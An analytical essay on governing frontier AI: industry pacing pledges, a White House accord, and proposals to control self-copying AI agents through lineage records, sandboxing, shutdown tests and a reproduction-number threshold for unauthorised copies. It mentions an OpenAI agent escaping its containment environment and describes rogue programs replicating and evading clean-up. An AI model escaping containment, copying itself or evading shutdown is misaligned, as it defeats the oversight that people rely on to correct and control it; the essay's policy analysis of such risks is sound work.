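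On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published "We Must Pace the Frontier". He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of development across the industry, and cooperating globally. Anthropic committed to the evaluators on its own, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to match it, as the Indian news agency ANI reported that month. Amodei called for coordination on slowing development, which would set a company back far more than admitting evaluators. One would expect companies to behave this way if they believed that restraint would put them at a disadvantage against competitors. Three days later Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary, although he mentioned that Meta had delayed a model over safety.

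The White House accord of 29 September barely counts against the claim, because it requires so little that a company can sign it without slowing down. President Trump and the heads of six companies, including all those named here, agreed to internal controls and outside auditors. NDTV Profit described the accord that month as voluntary and legally unenforceable.

The record up to early October suggests that companies can pause for a few weeks after a public failure despite competition. No leading company has tried a long pause on its own, so nobody knows how much a company would lose by it. The first real measurement would be OpenAI's share of customers over the following year, compared with that of rivals who kept training.

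### Controls on AI evolution

Other proposals target the evolution of AI systems themselves. Hendrycks recommended designing the systems' motives carefully, limiting what they can do, and building institutions that encourage cooperation. A single developer can do the first two, but by his own argument a less scrupulous developer would then take its customers. His approach therefore depends mostly on the institutions, which would have to make careless systems unprofitable. Fines are one way to do this, but in Lo and Zhao's model they help only within a certain range.

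Müller and his colleagues would control copying instead. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, they demand complete central control because anything less would breed resistance. But no control over software has ever been complete, so if they are right that partial control would fail, their proposal is hopeless.

The argument is too strong, because imperfect control can still eliminate a population if it removes even the most evasive members faster than they multiply. Suppose the hardest-to-find copies of a rogue program double in number between clean-ups, and each clean-up removes 60% of them. Every 100 copies become 200 and then 80, so a population of 1,000 would be gone after about 31 rounds. If each clean-up removed only 40%, every 100 would become 120, and the copies would spread. Vaccination eradicated smallpox without reaching everybody. The smallpox virus did not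 evolve a way round the vaccine, whereas bacteria have evolved resistance to most antibiotics, so biology offers examples of both outcomes. The result depends on whether defenders can improve their methods faster than their targets get better at evading them.

Rana and Singh would require developers of powerful agents to keep lineage records, which an inspector could check. The records would cover changes to prompts, memories, tools and add-ons as well as to the models. Existing rules mostly concern what a system is for and how capable it is, so they could miss the point at which a single system turns into a population of modified copies. With lineage records, an investigator who found a dangerous trait in one agent could look up which others had inherited it.

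They would also allow release only under certain conditions. An agent could not acquire cloud computing by itself or deploy itself without supervision. Each variant would carry a digital signature that its developer could revoke. It would run in a sandbox and have to pass shutdown tests in unfamiliar situations, and a separate party would log its riskier actions.

These are sensible rules, and a company could adopt most of them without slowing down much. But they do nothing about people who download a published model and ignore the rules, and OpenAI's trouble in September shows that an agent can escape an environment meant to contain it. Rana and Singh call the rules thresholds, but most are yes-or-no requirements. A true threshold would be a number, and epidemiologists already use a suitable one, the average number of new cases each case causes. For AI agents, it would be the average number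 of unauthorised copies that each copy makes before somebody deletes it. If that number is below one, an escaped lineage dies out even if no single clean-up is complete. Developers could estimate it by releasing harmless test programs on a closed network and seeing how quickly their security teams removed them.
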